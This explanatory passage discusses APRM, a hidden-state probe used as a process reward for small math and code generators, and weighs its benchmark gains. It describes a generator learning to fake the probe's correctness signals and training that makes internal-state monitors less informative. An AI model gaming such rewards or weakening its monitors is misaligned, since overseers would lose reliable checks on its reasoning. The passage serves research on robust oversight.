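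Han and colleagues added APRM to three training methods for a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and to two for a 4-billion-parameter one. Pass@8 rose by an average of 2.88 points across four mathematics benchmarks. About half of that gain came from AIME 2025, where the difference was one or two problems out of 30 in each comparison. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose by only about 0.8 points. In a later test on a 2-billion-parameter model, pass@8 rose by 4.8 points in mathematics and 3.0 in programming.

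None of the comparisons adds a text PRM's score to the advantage in the same way, so a small text verifier trained on the same solutions and updated as often might have produced the same gain. The results show that a reward from internal states can help small generators a little, but not that it helps more than a reward from text.

Han and colleagues periodically retrain APRM on new solutions, because a verifier fitted to a frozen model can fail once training changes that model. A linear probe scores a step from the generator's hidden state. The probe's weights are fixed, but the hidden state for the same text changes with every update. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) and a sound step produces the state (1, 0), which scores 2. If training shifts the same information to the second number, the state becomes (0, 1) and the score falls to −1, although the step has not changed. A text verifier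 avoids this problem because it gives the same text the same score however the generator changes.

Training also favours any solution whose states happen to score highly. A probe that relies on a sign of correctness, such as confidence, may lose accuracy once the generator learns to produce that sign in incorrect solutions. Retraining the probe on new answers should correct some of these errors, as it does in PRIME. However, Han and colleagues did not test APRM without these updates, so their results do not show how quickly a fixed probe would fail or how often the probe needs retraining.

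Using a signal as a reward can also make it less useful for monitoring. Researchers have found that penalising a model for the content of its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Rewards based on internal states might similarly weaken the probes developers use to check the model afterwards. Keeping some probes out of training would at least make this weakening easier to detect.
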